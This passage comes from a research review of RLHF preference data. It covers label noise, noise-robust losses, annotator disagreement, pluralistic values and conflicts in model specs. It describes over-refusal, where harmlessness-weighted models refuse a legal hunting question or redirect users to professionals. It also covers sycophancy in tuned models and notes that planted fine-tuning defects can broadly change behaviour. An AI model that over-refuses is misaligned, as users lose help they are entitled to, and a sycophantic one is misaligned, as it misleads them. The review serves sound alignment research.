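| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On the training tasks, the agents learned from both kinds of teacher about equally well. On new tasks, the agents with safe teachers did much worse. Even for the language model, where the difference was smallest, error rose by 57% with the safe teacher, compared with 7% with the other.

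The case with unlimited data is the most informative about causes because the agent copied its teacher perfectly on every training task. The failure must therefore come from tasks missing from the training set, rather than from wrong examples or too few examples of the training tasks. This fits the definition of a structural failure and suggests that a developer needs to cover more situations to teach safe behaviour than to teach competence.

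It is not yet known whether the same is true of RLHF. Slutzky and colleagues point out that they studied only imitation, which Kirk and colleagues found to generalise worse than RLHF. Slutzky and colleagues' error measure also counts harmless departures from the teacher, and their language model was tiny by current standards. However, a reward model would have to learn the same complicated relationship between a task and its safe execution from comparisons, which contain less information than full demonstrations. An experiment could settle this by training agents on preference pairs from a safe and an unsafe judge, then comparing the agents on new tasks.

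## Experiments that corrupt, clean or replace the labels

The gold-model experiments produced overoptimisation from correct labels, but real datasets also contain wrong ones. To measure how much harm these cause, researchers keep the same pairs and change the labels. They flip some at random, reverse the ones that look wrong, or have a language model relabel everything. If isolated errors cause most of the failures, a model should get much worse when researchers add errors and much better when they remove them.

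One reason to blame dataset errors is that they seem to be common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collect published estimates and conclude that 20 to 40% of the labels used in training are wrong. (Yang Gao of Google is not the Gao who ran the overoptimisation experiments at OpenAI.) The estimates count a label as wrong if it differs from a reference such as an expert's judgement, so some of these errors may be honest disagreements. Even half that error rate would be high, though, and correcting labels is a smaller change than replacing RLHF.

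### Flipping labels at random

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness; UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled; votes from Chatbot Arena; and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The reward models were built from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on test pairs, and the median of the 16 results was about 93%.

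These shares look better than they are, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. Their meaning depends on how accurate the reward model was before the flips, so the table converts the lowest, median and highest shares for several starting accuracies. The figures in brackets show how much of the reward model's advantage over chance remains.

| Accuracy before flipping | Lowest share (78.9%) | Median share (93%) | Highest share (95.4%) |
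|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51% (9%) | 60% (70%) | 62% (80%) |
| 70% | 55% (26%) | 65% (76%) | 67% (84%) |
| 75% | 59% (37%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (86%) |
| 80% | 63% (44%) | 74% (81%) | 76% (88%) |

Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF had the lowest share. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller reward model that agreed with 74% of the HH-RLHF labels it had trained on, so 65 to 70% is a reasonable guess for new pairs. If Llama2-7B started in that range, it ended up at 51 to 55% and lost between 74% and 91% of its advantage over chance. If it started at 63.4%, it lost the entire advantage. The typical reward model lost only about a quarter of its advantage.

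A formula that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive for noisy labels helps explain why random flips usually do limited damage. If a share η of labels flips at random, an answer that used to win a share p of its comparisons now wins

η + (1 − 2η) × p

The winner stays the same while η is below one half, as in the presenter example, but its lead over an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. Measuring this smaller lead equally well takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels is therefore like throwing away 84% of the pairs.

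Shen and colleagues' other results roughly support this. When they trained on part of a dataset with unaltered labels, 10 to 25% of the pairs was often enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, though PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. Flipping labels also made the reward models less confident without reversing most of their rankings, as the formula predicts.

Accuracy on HH-RLHF fell more than the formula suggests. Shen and colleagues suspect that the dataset contained many errors to begin with, because confidence fell faster on it than on most of the other datasets. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would leave 40% wrong. Llama2-7B may also have memorised the wrong labels, since two smaller models kept 89% and 90% of their accuracy on the same data. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept 93%, but Meta had already trained it on part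 of HH-RLHF with the original labels.

Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects the trained policy. They used a gold model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies, then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters on these labels by DPO and counted how often the gold model preferred its answers to those of the reference policy. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. The trained policy still won more than half the time at 45% noise. Training made it worse than the reference policy only at 50% noise, where the labels carry no information.

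The formula predicts this shape. Going from 10% to 20% noise is like losing 44% of the data, while going from 40% to 45% is like losing 75%. Shen and colleagues call preference datasets "extremely noise invariant" and Gao and colleagues call training "highly sensitive" to noise, but the two descriptions mostly apply to different parts of the same curve. A developer has little to gain from checking labels if 10% are wrong, but checking could matter a great deal if 40% are.

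Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise: labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often when the two answers were nearly equal, and labels from a simulated rater who misjudged each answer by a random amount. At the same overall noise rate, all three did similar harm. A stronger KL penalty did not generally help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse.

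Filtering out pairs whose gold scores were close together worked better. For the two kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs, the policy improved even when the filter discarded more than half the data. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. The test is optimistic because a developer has no gold model and must guess which pairs are close using a reward model trained on the noisy labels.

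The choice of dataset can matter more than its size or its errors. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons from outside the training data. On its safety questions, models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than models trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this, because scores on those questions hardly changed until about 40% of the labels had been flipped. A more likely explanation is that PKU-SafeRLHF has better coverage of the relevant situations and answers.

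### Estimating how many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives low probability. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit replies. If the last two figures were true error rates, those datasets would be nearly useless.

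The program's flags probably don't measure how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. The dataset has 160,800 pairs and the program checked 321,600 items, exactly twice as many, so it seems to have judged each answer on its own. But whether a rater chooses an answer also depends on the other answer in the pair. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each pair consists of two random answers, and raters always choose the better one. An answer of quality 0.7 then has a 30% chance of being paired with a better one, in which case the program would flag the correct label "rejected" as suspicious. Over all answers, a program that flags every label with less than a 50% chance would flag 25% of them, although none is wrong. If the two answers in a pair tend to be similar in quality, the share rises towards 50%.

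The format of the labels may also explain why the other three datasets look so clean. For those, Pan and colleagues used scores that raters or models had given to individual answers, and the score for one answer does not depend on the other answer in the pair.

Revel and colleagues compared human labels on pairs of answers with the scores of a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same answers. It agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

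This is only limited independent confirmation that many of the labels are wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two answers in 73% of all pairs, and the agreement rates can only concern the rest. If ties are equally common in every group, both models contradict the human label in only about 4% of the dataset. Revel and colleagues looked at some pairs themselves and often found the answers indistinguishable. Most of the 26% may therefore be close calls, in which neither label is clearly wrong.

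### Reversing and replacing suspect labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried correcting labels in this way. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, then flipped the labels on the 25% of pairs where it scored the rejected answer higher. A policy trained by DPO on the original labels had a win rate of 51.0% against the reference policy, and one trained on the flipped labels had a win rate of 55.7%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, they flipped 20% of the labels and the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain on HH-RLHF is probably real, but the one on TL;DR could be chance.

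Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more errors than they introduced. This is plausible because a reward model averages over many similar pairs, so if errors are random, it can be right where an individual label is wrong. The better policy is also some evidence from outside the reward model. However, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the policy. If language models share preferences that differ from people's, moving the labels towards those preferences would raise the win rate even if the original labels were correct.

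The labels may also have become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Xu and colleagues treated the flipped labels as the truth in the rest of their study. They later relabelled the whole dataset with a different reward model, which agreed with only about 90% of those labels. The policy trained on the new labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the policy trained on the labels treated as true. Adding real errors should not help, so either the flipped labels still contained mistakes or DPO benefits from labels that follow a simple pattern, whether or not they are right. Having new raters label a sample of the flipped pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

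Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to save human effort. In their method, GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels picks out the likely mistakes, and people correct only those. With corrections to 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Correcting the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it far less. But the corrections came from the flipped dataset, so a reward model's predictions stood in for human judgments. Real raters are less predictable, so the savings would probably be smaller with them.

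One of their control experiments shows the limits of cleaning labels without outside information. Starting from labels by GPT-4o mini, they used the reward model to relabel its own training data for five rounds without human corrections. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with corrections. A reward model learns the mistakes that GPT-4o mini makes consistently instead of averaging them out, so it cannot then detect them in the labels.

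When GPT-4o's labels replaced all the human labels, the final policy won 49.2% of the time on HH-RLHF and 59.2% on TL;DR, close to the results with the original labels.

The strongest case for curation is Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), a family of open reward models. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs, had people verify a small part of them, and used language models guided by the verified labels to curate the rest. They then trained on the remaining 26 million pairs. The models have at most 8 billion parameters but led seven standard tests when they came out. Based on their own comparisons, the developers attribute this to the quality of the curation as well as the amount of data. Because people supplied the verified labels, this process is much less circular than letting a reward model check itself. However, curation also changed which prompts and answers were in the data, so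 the results do not isolate the effect of correcting labels. Three reward models from the same developer also did poorly in the RMGAP test described earlier.

### Errors that point the same way

Labelling errors that all favour the same kind of answer do more harm than the same number of random errors. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one when they read both carefully. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the short answer still gets 56% of them. But if a fifth of the labels are wrong because hurried raters mistook length for effort, the short answer's share drops to 40%, and the reward model learns to prefer the long one.

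Cleaning the labels can then make the dataset worse. The reward model's predictions will contradict the 40% of labels that favour the short answer, all of which are honest. If a developer flips those labels, every label will favour the long answer, although most raters prefer the short one. Pan and colleagues propose a filter that discards labels that clash with those of similar answers, but they acknowledge that it may fail when errors look like a systematic pattern.

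Reward models also have biases of their own. When Revel and colleagues used a language model to change the tone of some answers without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the answers sounded contributed significantly to the drop.

The noise that Shen, Gao and Wang and their colleagues added does not favour any particular kind of answer, so we can infer little about shared biases from the robustness they found. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) and Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that small, deliberately planted defects in fine-tuning data can have wide effects on a model's behaviour.

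Honest disagreement causes a similar problem for methods that allow for errors during training. Wang and colleagues build the noise formula into the loss. If Δ is the gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, and a = η/(1 − η), their loss is

loss = −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)]

With a = 0 this is the ordinary loss, which grows without limit as the reward model's prediction moves further from a label. The labels that fit worst therefore have the greatest influence. With η = 0.2, the new loss never exceeds 1.39, and a label's influence shrinks when the prediction is very far from it, so the model can leave a few hard-to-fit labels unfitted.

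Wang and colleagues recommend setting η on the high side, because they prove that an overestimate still leads to the right solution. The proof assumes that one answer in each pair is correct and that everybody would choose it if they made no mistakes. That assumption fails for the nervous presenter if 73% of raters really want the warm answer and 27% the blunt one, and a method that removes noise well can then also remove the minority's preference. With η = 0.2, the fitted gap doubles from about 1 to about 2. With η = 0.3, it grows without limit, because a 30% error rate would account for every vote for the blunt answer.

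### Changing the data or the training objective

Wang and colleagues tested their loss by flipping labels in TL;DR and in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, in addition to any errors already there. The table gives the win rates of a 3-billion-parameter policy against its reference policy, as judged by GPT-5.

| Training method and dataset | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
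| DPO, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO with the corrected loss, HH-RLHF | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| DPO, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO with the corrected loss, TL;DR | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The corrected loss did at least as well with 40% of the labels flipped as ordinary DPO did with none flipped. Part of the harm that people attribute to bad labels therefore comes from how DPO uses them, and developers can reduce that harm without identifying which labels are wrong.

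The corrected loss also helped when no labels had been flipped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. Another possible reason is that ordinary DPO widens the gap between the two answers in a training pair too far, whether or not the label is right. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap and does not estimate an error rate, reached 86.5% on the unflipped TL;DR data.

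In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly compared the two kinds of change in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents invent ways to repair known faults in language models, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth. In some runs the agents could choose the data but had to use supervised fine-tuning. The results are given as the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the best method closed, combined over several tests.

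| What the agents could choose | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on data of their own making | 4.5% |
| The same, with a KL term added | 18.7% |
| Any data and any training method | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. The jump from 4.5% to 18.7% supports this, because the agents had the same freedom to choose data in both runs. The 26.4% is harder to interpret because the agents in that run could change both the data and the objective, and no run let them choose the objective freely while the data stayed fixed. Nearly all of the methods these unrestricted agents proposed for sycophancy still trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the data may have mattered in combination with the method.

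The rules also barred the agents from writing the training answers themselves or taking them from any larger model, though such data would probably have helped most. "Free" data meant templates, public datasets and whatever a small model could produce on its own. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues call the comparison a case study of one failure in one model.

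The experiment bears only indirectly on RLHF because it repaired a finished model and did not correct, corrupt or collect any human preference labels. It therefore can't show what share of sycophancy comes from wrong labels. It does suggest that new examples alone may not remove a fault if the developer keeps the same objective.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than Qwen3.5-2B. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of failure, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. The examples were new and targeted failures that the developers already knew how to measure. The result therefore supports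 filling gaps in the data, but the experiment did not test correcting old labels.

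## Measurements of disagreement among annotators and between training aims

When two raters choose different answers from the same pair, one may have made a mistake, or their preferences may conflict. The experiments with flipped labels could not show which is more common in real data, because the researchers added the errors themselves.

### What agreement rates measure

The labellers OpenAI hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the HH-RLHF dataset only about 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since OpenAI's labellers all followed the same detailed ones, while Anthropic let its crowdworkers apply their own idea of a helpful answer.

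*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses individual judgements from two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs, and the difference between an annotator's scores is treated as that annotator's preference. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version counts strong opposite preferences as worse disagreement than slight ones. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed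 pairs, so its users would have seen more agreement than there was.

None of these figures can distinguish mistakes from differences in values. If 73% of the labels on the nervous presenter's pair favour the warm answer, two random raters agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). That rate is the same whether the other 27% of labels come from random slips or from raters who prefer the blunt answer.

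The two cases come apart when the same raters judge the pair again. Raters with firm but different tastes always repeat their choice, whereas raters who all slip at random repeat it only 61% of the time. If a rater's two choices are independent, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across raters

where p is each rater's own probability of choosing the warm answer. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much people differ, and the shortfall of self-agreement from 100% measures how much they waver. Neither reveals a bias that all raters share.

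### Whether raters repeat their choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. In some of the remaining 32% of cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

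A rater who picks a personal favourite 80% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time. By the formula above, agreement between different people on such pairs could not exceed 68% on average, even if they all had the same taste. Much of the disagreement on similar tasks may therefore come from individual raters choosing inconsistently. This comparison is only suggestive, because separating inconsistency from differences in taste requires measuring how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs.

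People can be inconsistent even within a single sitting. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had contributed to a preference dataset in 2023. (Hannah Rose Kirk, who led this work, is not the Kirk whose team compared RLHF with imitation.) Each person talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked them. The model with the highest rating also came first in the ranking 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

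The same people were much more consistent about what they want in general. In 2023 they had each written a short statement of how an AI model should behave, and two years later 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own statement is easier than repeating a choice, and 47% of participants did edit theirs, though mostly in small ways. Still, people's labels can evidently change even when their values stay the same.

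Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When a pair came up again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. One point is a generous margin, and the ratings measured similarity rather than preference, but the disagreement looks more like people applying different standards than like carelessness.

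Some labels may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper distinguishes genuine preferences from these "non-attitudes", from preferences that people make up on the spot, and from artefacts of the task. One artefact arises when "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters will choose consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

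Ghafouri and colleagues then tested two datasets by leaving out the most inconsistent annotators. The majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency tends in particular directions, so it resembles systematic rater bias more than isolated errors. But leaving annotators out also changes whose views count. If people with mixed feelings about a topic rate it less consistently, the filter removes part of public opinion along with the noise.

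### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading disputed pairs and sorting them into ten categories. A pair can belong to several categories, so the categories' shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | How the two answers differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | They follow different reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
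| Length | One gives more detail or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | They use lists, headings or paragraphs differently | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | They differ in creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | They assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One is more cautious about possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | They differ on whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
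| Answering or refusing | One complies and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Style of refusal | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | One or both contain false statements or other faults | 14% | 24% |

Only the last category directly concerns mistakes, and those mistakes are in the answers. Disagreement over a false statement reflects a labelling error if a rater missed the statement, but not if the rater noticed it and minded it less. The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests contributing to over 75% of cases.

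That conclusion is plausible but probably too strong as a measure of conflict. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. Many pairs differ in length whether or not people disagree about them, so the researchers would need to code undisputed pairs in the same way to show that length causes disagreement. The selection also left out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, where annotators probably waver most. Each share could be off by around ten percentage points, because the samples had only 50 to 100 disputed pairs from each dataset.

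The paper's tests of reward models do not depend on those shares. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority's labels gave disputed and undisputed pairs score gaps of about the same size. Using small gaps to identify the disputed MultiPref pairs scored 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread for each answer scored 0.62 and predicted individual choices just as accurately as the ordinary model. This supports the proposal by Siththaranjan and colleagues to learn a distribution of scores, although 0.62 is still far from reliable.

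Language models that judge other models have the same weakness. One widely used judging prompt produced a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. A developer who relies on such a judge would not notice that a model satisfies only one side of a dispute.

### Differences between people and countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. They encouraged conversations about values and controversies, where they expected people to disagree. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic. Compared with the overall ranking, Palm 2 placed four places lower among people in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial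 conversations but poorly in open-ended ones.

Some of this movement is due to chance. Random samples of 100 participants produced noisy rankings of the top ten models, and many countries contributed fewer than 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model might rank lower in one region because people there ask about topics it handles badly.

In the representative American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it appeared with three randomly chosen rivals. Chance would give 25%, so Americans share some preferences, but they still chose a rival more than half the time. Not all of those choices were due to lasting differences in taste, since the same person's preferences can also vary from one occasion to the next.

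The PRISM survey suggests that people differ most over whether a model should reflect their own values. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, and most gave similar scores. Their ratings for reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, almost twice as large as for the other three qualities. A single reward for factual accuracy therefore conflicts with fewer people's wishes than a single reward for taking the right moral tone.

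Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a more controlled survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose between answers written or selected to express different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share were in each of the four corners. Because values varied widely within countries, a separate model for each country would still serve many people badly.

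The spread in participants' averages somewhat overstates the conflict between them, because each person saw only 20 of the 60 requests, perhaps seven for each scale. If people had picked at random between a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would also have centred on the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some would have landed in every corner. Repeat answers from the same people would show how much of the variation reflects real disagreement.

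In English, all 21 models the researchers tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of the human scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards tradition. Raters can't choose an answer they never see. For example, a grieving user who wants religious comfort can't express that preference if all the condolences offered are secular. Poor response coverage can therefore make the labels show less disagreement than exists in the population.

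Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In a training test, a language model labelled pairs of answers according to one chosen value at a time. Models trained on ordinary samples barely moved towards that value, even when the samples came from 21 different models, so more labels on such samples would not have helped. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time.

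Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement can be studied directly. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

If people's tastes conflict strongly, a model tuned to each person should clearly beat one tuned to everyone's pooled labels. When Kirk and colleagues compared the two in PRISM-X, people rated the personal version 5.8 points above an ordinary Llama model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from what the raters had in common. This may reflect limited data as much as shared tastes, since the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons. The tuned models also wrote longer and more sycophantic answers, which people rated more highly, so part of the shared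 gain reflects shared biases.

### Choosing answers that divide people less

A developer can also take account of disagreement after training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, sample several answers from a model and choose between them with a score that penalises disagreement:

cautious score = −(1/c) × ln(average of exp(−c × rating))

Here c (β in the paper) sets the degree of caution. Suppose everyone rates one answer 8, while 80% of people rate another 10 and the rest rate it 2. The second answer has the higher average, 8.4, but with c = 1 its cautious score is only 3.6, so the method picks the first. As c falls towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary average. As c grows, it approaches the lowest rating, which is similar to how MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of the worst-off group.

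Developers rarely have several human ratings of a new answer. DARC therefore estimates disagreement by rewording the answer several times and measuring how much a reward model's score varies. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average score and length.

On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, people gave DARC's best version an average rating of 8.34, compared with 7.62 for the answer with the highest reward. The standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The best rival method that also left the model unchanged averaged 7.99, with a standard deviation of 1.13. A model retrained with a version of DPO designed for noisy labels came closer, averaging 8.25 with a standard deviation of 0.91. On the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement, DARC gained only 0.13 points, and 80 of 100 comparisons were ties.

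If DARC only found compromises, it should reduce the spread but barely change the average. The rise in the average suggests that DARC also avoids answers the reward model had overrated, since an unstable score can be a sign of error. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that DARC works than of why it works. DARC also needs an acceptable compromise among the model's samples, so it can't fix poor response coverage.

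### Helpfulness against harmlessness

One developer's aims can conflict even if all the raters agree. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built HH-RLHF in 2022, they collected two sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer for one set, and tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer for the other. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, because refusing tends to make an answer both less harmful and less helpful. Training on both sets worked much better, but policies that put too much weight on harmlessness tended to send users to a professional whenever a question was slightly sensitive.

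In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues separated the aims. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and the team trained a reward model on the first set of labels and a *cost model* on the second. The policy then maximised reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

maximise: average reward − λ × average cost

The weight λ rises during training when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2%. With a fixed weight, a helpful enough answer can offset any amount of harm. A limit prevents this on average, although individual answers can still exceed it.

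Both approaches commit the model to one balance between objectives. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model on many balances, and the user or developer states the desired one in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the reward is the sum of the separate rewards, weighted to match the prompt. The method, MAESTRO, gradually shifts training towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. On most tasks, it offered the best range of trade-offs among the methods tested. Training took 9 hours on one chip, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models.

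The model's answers also show that the conflict depends on how a developer measures each aim. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and others when all the weight was on helpfulness. At equal weights it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so a developer who took the law into account when scoring harmlessness would have much less reason to favour refusal. Some of the measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore comes from a fault in the harmlessness score.

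Other aims hardly conflict. When Lee and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were to the point and faithful to the original, the scores from the two reward models were almost independent. There was little to trade off, and many weightings of the two rewards were worse than others on both counts.

### Conflicts within written specifications

Developers increasingly describe the behaviour they want in long documents, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model spec. Language models then use these documents to produce training signals. If the principles in a document contradict each other, the training signals will too, however carefully the model applies the principles.

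Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such contradictions by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

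Companies may want their models to behave differently, so divergence doesn't by itself point to a fault. A test of five OpenAI models is more informative because the company trained all of them to follow the same published spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 0.7% of the cases where they differed least and 9.7% of the cases where they differed most. If the models give very different answers and none complies, the spec may leave no acceptable option. The researchers found, for instance, that the instruction to assume good intentions clashes with safety rules when a request could serve either research or harm.

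For about 90% of even the most divisive requests, at least one of the five models gave an answer that most judges accepted. Under a stricter rule, where one objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49% of these requests. Because the requests were designed to cause trouble, these rates do not show how often principles conflict in ordinary use.

The judges disagreed with each other about as often as human raters do. Each pair gave the same verdict 68 to 77% of the time, and their kappa was 0.42. The researchers checked cases by hand and attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the spec rather than oversight. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting plan because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established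 theories made it misleading. Clearer wording in the spec could settle such a case, but the developer would first have to decide which reading it wants.

### Whether context, instructions and capability remove the conflict

Many of these conflicts may exist only because the data omit the situation in which a response was given. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that models often fail by pursuing the wrong aim for the situation. In their view, a single reward is adequate when the aims are measurable, stable and can legitimately be traded off, as with code that has to pass tests. In other cases, the context determines which aims apply and which ones, such as privacy, should never be sacrificed for helpfulness. If so, a model that recognises the situation would face fewer conflicts than an average over all situations suggests.

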